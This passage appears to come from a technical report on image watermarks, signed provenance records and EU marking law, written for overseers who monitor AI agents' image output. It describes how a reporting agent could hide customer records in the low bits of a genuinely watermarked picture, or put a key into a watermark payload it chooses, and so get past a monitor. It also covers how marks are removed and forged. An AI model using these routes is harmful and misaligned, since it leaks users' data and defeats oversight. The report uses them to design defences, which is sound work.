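|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98 | 99.72 | 98.06 |
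| WAM | 90.6 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 31.2 |

Reading a watermark's payload is harder than detecting the watermark. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, and the decoder got 99.59 per cent of them right after edits of random strength. If errors were independent, the whole payload would be correct 0.9959¹³⁶ ≈ 57 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures. The test also left out error correction, which an operator can add.

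Google's researchers ran this comparison themselves, on photographs. Charts are likely to be harder, because Gowal and colleagues list logos with a few uniform colours and nearly uniform images among the difficult cases. They say an operator can choose not to mark such content. A bar chart that the reporting agent draws with its own code has no mark, because no image generator was involved.

### A mark set in the starting noise

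The other design puts the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, where a sender can also hide a message. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) introduced the idea, arranging the noise so that its frequency spectrum contains a pattern of rings. The detector estimates the noise from the finished picture and looks for the rings. The mark survives cropping, rotation and colour changes well, but it can't hold a payload.

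Gaussian Shading, from 2024, uses the signs of the random numbers from which an image generator starts. In its basic form, a secret key fixes which of the 16,384 numbers are positive and which negative, and only their sizes vary from picture to picture. A single picture looks ordinary, but pictures made with the same key resemble one another more than they otherwise would. Levecque and colleagues list Gaussian Shading among methods for hiding messages, although its designers published it as a watermark.

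Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, removed this resemblance with a *pseudorandom code*, which produces a fresh pattern of signs for every picture. Without the key, the patterns look random. With the key, the detector knows a large number of small groups of positions, usually three each, in which the signs should multiply to a known value. It works as follows:

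1. It runs the model backwards and estimates the starting noise.
2. It takes the sign of each number, and gives more weight to large numbers because their signs are more reliable.
3. It counts how many groups multiply to the right value.

About half the groups come out right by chance in an unmarked picture, and more do in a marked one, even if many signs are wrong. Suppose the detector has 1,000 independent groups and ignores the weights. A group comes out right when none or two of its three signs are wrong. If a share e of the signs is wrong, the probability of this is (1 − e)³ + 3e²(1 − e). The table leaves out the small amount of noise that the code deliberately adds.

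| Signs recovered wrongly | Groups that come out right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 756 |
| 25 per cent | 562 |
| 40 per cent | 504 |
| 50 per cent | 500 |

An unmarked picture gives 500, plus or minus about 16, and would reach 562 only about once in 20,000 times, so the detector can still recognise a mark when a quarter of the signs are wrong. When 40 per cent are wrong, this detector can't tell the picture from an unmarked one.

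Gunn and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays below a limit the operator sets when creating the key. In their tests, the detector found every mark in unedited pictures and 94 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 20, which visibly blurred the pictures. A neural network trained on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures did no better than chance at telling new ones apart, though it learned to recognise every other watermark in the comparison. Gunn and colleagues advise against relying on the mark where secrecy is critical, because the proof of undetectability requires larger parameters than they used.

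The same properties would suit a dishonest sender. The mark can carry 512 bits robustly, or about 2,500 bits if nobody tries to remove it. The larger capacity is about 312 bytes, enough for three customer records of 100 bytes each.

### How often an unmarked picture passes

A simpler kind of detector reads a string of bits from the picture and compares it with the operator's signature. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses this test for a watermark built into the last stage of an image generator. The detector must tolerate a few wrong bits because edits damage the watermark, but each extra error it accepts makes a false alarm more likely.

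Suppose the signature has 32 bits and the detector accepts up to two wrong ones. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, all 2³² possible strings are equally likely. The strings that pass are:

- no wrong bits: 1
- one wrong bit: 32
- two wrong bits: 32 × 31 / 2 = 496

The false-positive rate is therefore 529/2³², or about 1.2 in ten million. The next table shows the effect of a stricter or looser rule. Its last two columns give the share of marked pictures that the detector would find if edits had independently damaged 5 or 10 per cent of the bits.

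| Wrong bits accepted | False alarms | Found, 5 per cent damaged | Found, 10 per cent damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 19 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 | 1 in 8.1 million | 79 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 5 | 1 in 17,700 | 99.5 per cent | 91 per cent |

A social network that checks 100 million new images a day would get about 12 false alarms daily if it allowed up to two wrong bits in a match. The rate grows if the operator compares each picture with many signatures. If an overseer put a different signature in each of 1,000 recipients' copies of the report to trace leaks, an unrelated picture would have about a 1 in 8,100 chance of matching one of them. To keep false alarms at one in a million with 48-bit signatures, Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matching bits for one user and 44 for 1,000 users. With 100,000 users, they identified the right user for 98 per cent of unedited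 pictures, but only 40 per cent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

The weak point of this arithmetic is its assumption of fair coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that their network's raw output for unmarked pictures was biased and that its bits were correlated, so they added a step to correct both. Correlated bits can greatly increase the false-positive rate. If the 32 bits came in 16 identical pairs, allowing two wrong bits would mean allowing one wrong pair, and the rate would be 17/2¹⁶, about one in 3,900 instead of one in 8.1 million.

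Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption by using real unmarked pictures, but this limits how low a false positive rate they can demonstrate. The smallest possible p-value with n pictures is 1/(n + 1), so demonstrating a rate of one in ten million requires about ten million unmarked pictures.

### Edits and deliberate removal

Watermarks generally survive everyday edits better than deliberate attacks, but some everyday edits still destroy them. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) cropped and resized pictures that had Gunn and colleagues' watermark. The pictures looked intact, but about half of the recovered signs were wrong, and the decoder consistently failed to read the watermark.

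They also prove that no watermark based on this kind of code can reliably survive edits that independently change more than half of its bits. At exactly half, the recovered bits are as random as those from an unmarked picture, so any detector that accepts them will also accept unmarked pictures. The limit applies to the bits the detector recovers, not to the visible picture, so a detector that worked out how the picture had been cropped could in principle realign it and recover more of the bits.

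*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CECMark, a newer design that writes only to the largest starting numbers because their signs are the most stable. Its designers tested it on one older image model. It was more accurate than Gaussian Shading, a pseudorandom-code mark and T2SMark under all 56 kinds of edit they tried, with a false-positive rate below one in 100,000.

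Redrawing a picture with a generative model is a more serious threat. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) reports that editing with a diffusion model can severely weaken or erase marks designed to be robust, even if the person editing doesn't intend to. In the sales report example, the reporting agent might lose the mark by asking an image editor to remove a stray object from the cover.

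Google's mark has also failed against deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues hardened it against some weak regeneration models and aimed to make attacks by outsiders impractical at scale. *MarkNull* (2026) tested it on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, using Gemini's verification feature to look for the mark, and reports a "catastrophic failure" against the more advanced attacks. Twenty pictures are too few to give a precise failure rate, but an overseer should not treat a missing mark as evidence that a picture didn't come from Google.

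Many generated pictures never had a watermark. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce starting-noise watermarks on open-source models, because whoever runs the model chooses the noise. An agent that runs such a model itself can leave the watermark out.

### Marks copied onto other pictures

Forgery matters more than removal to an overseer who wants to trust marked files. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested whether an attacker with one marked picture could transfer its mark to unrelated pictures. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detectors accepted 92 to 97 per cent of forged Tree-Ring marks and all the forged Gaussian Shading marks. The attacker used the same image model as the operator, which probably helped. Less than 1 per cent of forgeries aimed at the study's own design passed.

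Forging a watermark doesn't seem to require access to the operator's model or key. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that can remove or copy marks added to finished pictures, using only one example. But forgery has limits. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) finds that a forger who has to work with a substitute model can't avoid some distortion.

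People may even have an honest reason to forge a watermark. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can alter a real photograph so that AI companies skip it when they collect training data. The altered photograph imitates the watermark of a generator that builds images piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. A monitor would then wrongly class the photograph as AI-generated.

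Gowal and colleagues try to prevent a mark from being copied onto another picture by making the mark depend on the picture. They also suggest that the operator keep a database with a short numerical summary of every picture it generates, and accept a picture only if it has the right payload and resembles one in the database. A new chart with a copied mark would fail the second test. The database is large and produces more false matches as it grows, so the operator has to delete old entries.

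### Content Credentials and what a signature covers

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The records are called *Content Credentials*. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have all adopted ways to attach provenance information to their models' output.

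When a program exports a picture with Content Credentials, it does three things:

1. It writes a list of statements, such as the tool that made the picture, the edits and any earlier files that went into it.
2. It calculates a hash of the file's content, leaving out the space for the record itself, and adds the hash to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key and attaches a certificate that names the key's holder.

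The recipient's program recalculates the picture's hash, checks the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. After any later change to the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed record, whereas a watermark is meant to survive changes.

The record is easy to lose. A PNG stores it in an ancillary chunk, which a program may drop when it saves the picture again. A screenshot never contains it. Gowal and colleagues note that programs often strip such metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose. From the file alone, the recipient can't tell whether a missing record was stripped or never existed. A watermark can help because its payload can point to a copy of the record in a database. Forgery remains possible, so the recipient should compare the picture with the one that the stored record describes.

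| What the monitor finds | What the overseer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a trusted signer | The signer made these statements, and nobody has changed the file since | Whether the statements are true, and what else was in the file when the signer signed it |
| Signature that doesn't match | Somebody changed the file or the record | Whether the change was malicious or just a new crop |
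| No signed record | Nothing about the file's origin | Whether a record ever existed |
| Watermark | The picture probably came from that generator | Whether someone copied the mark or edited the picture afterwards |
| No watermark | Very little | Whether someone removed the mark |

A signature can help someone leak data. If the reporting agent hides customer records in the lowest bits of the chart's pixel values before an approved program signs the file, the person receiving the leak can use the signature to confirm that the hidden records arrived undamaged. A downstream agent can't check the signed provenance record at all if its model receives only the picture.

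Provenance data can also leak information. A C2PA record may include small previews of earlier files, so a name cropped out of a screenshot could still be legible in the preview. Data loss prevention (DLP) software should therefore scan the record as well as the page, and the signing program should leave out anything the recipient doesn't need. Watermark payloads can hold user IDs, timestamps or model details, and Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders should not be able to read them. They criticise T2SMark for using 16-bit keys, which leave only 65,536 possibilities to try.

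### Why cleaning and marking conflict

A sanitizer that reliably destroys hidden messages will destroy watermarks too, since a robust watermark is a hidden message designed to survive alteration. Frants and Agaian's sanitizer makes it harder to retrace a diffusion model's steps, which detectors for Tree-Ring and pseudorandom-code watermarks also need to do. They did not test it on watermarks, and it might well leave the stronger ones readable. JPEG compression at quality 70 was enough to stop every hidden message in their test, whereas Gunn and colleagues' watermark usually survived heavier compression, at quality 20.

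An overseer can't choose a cleaning strength that keeps a watermark but removes a message hidden by the same method. If a treatment leaves a 512-bit watermark readable, a sender can use the same watermarking method to get 512 bits of stolen data through, enough for two 256-bit keys.

A monitor could also exempt files that have a watermark, as Metere's monitor exempts files signed with an approved key. Exempting watermarked files is much riskier. An attacker might copy the mark onto another picture, but usually wouldn't need to. The agent can ask Gemini for a picture, which comes with a genuine mark, and then write customer records into the lowest bits of its pixel values. The mark survives because its designers made it resistant to small changes, so the monitor lets the picture through.

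A signature over the exact file doesn't have this weakness. It supports an exemption if the overseer controls the signing program and limits what the agent can put into it. Content Credentials from an outside image service give less assurance. They show that the picture is unchanged since it left the service, but the agent may have conveyed a few bits by choosing the prompt or picking one picture from many.

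### Cleaning first and marking afterwards

The overseer can avoid most of the conflict by replacing the old mark instead of trying to preserve it:

1. The monitor looks for watermarks and signed records in the original file, and logs what it finds.
2. It checks the visible content and cleans the picture.
3. A trusted program adds a new watermark if the overseer wants one.
4. It writes a new provenance record and signs the finished file.

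Signing has to come last, because adding a watermark after signing would change the pixels and invalidate the signature. The agent must not have access to the file between cleaning and signing, or it could put the hidden message back.

A trusted program also needs to choose the new payload. SynthID-O's 136 bits have room for a 128-bit encryption key, so an agent that could choose the payload could send a key inside the overseer's own watermark. The agent can't send anything this way if the program uses the same payload for every file. If each report needs a different payload, the program can pick a random number for each one and keep a private list matching numbers to reports.

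The main loss from cleaning is independent evidence of origin. An outsider may no longer find Google's mark in the cover picture and then has to rely on the company's statement that the monitor found one earlier. An investigator can later check that statement against the log and the archived original. But if the mark was forged, the company's new record repeats the false attribution with a valid signature. The company should therefore record that the monitor detected a Google watermark, not that Google made the picture.

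An overseer can't skip the cleaning and rely on the new mark to overwrite whatever was there. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark is an easy and general way to damage the first. This may wipe out Google's mark, but nobody has shown that it reliably destroys a message hidden by an unknown method. Someone outside the company can also overwrite the overseer's mark in the same way.

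The best method depends on the picture. If the overseer regenerates a cover picture, the trusted program can put a watermark in the new starting noise. This can't be done to a finished picture, so a photograph needs a watermark added to its pixels instead. A chart with flat colours is hard to mark invisibly, and changing its pixels again could damage small labels. A signed record alone is probably enough for a chart that goes to known recipients, as long as they keep the original file.

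A company that adds watermarks also has to keep its detectors for years. Gowal and colleagues point out that an operator can update a detector at any time but can't change the marks in pictures already in circulation.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 have had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026.

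The later date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A code of practice describes how to comply with the EU AI Act's marking rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. Companies that don't sign it will have to justify their own measures to the authorities, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The law firm also reports that the Commission has found no single marking technique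 that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several, such as metadata and a watermark. This fits the evidence that each technique fails easily on its own.

The European Commission (2026) has also drawn up guidelines on Article 50. It prepared the text for approval in July, with formal adoption to follow once the translations were ready. The guidelines exclude several kinds of output that matter for agents. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* lists machine-to-machine outputs and the intermediate stages of closed production workflows among these, but final outputs still need a mark. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that output in a closed environment is exempt only if it stays inside the organisation and is protected by safeguards such as access controls.

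In the sales report example, a generated picture that passes only from the reporting agent to the planning agent may therefore have no mark, possibly without the provider having broken any rule. A monitor between the two agents can't treat a missing mark as suspicious. If the company publishes the report, the exemption for closed environments no longer applies to the picture. The provider of the image generator is responsible for marking it, but a company whose sanitizer strips the mark before publication should find out whether it has to add a new one.
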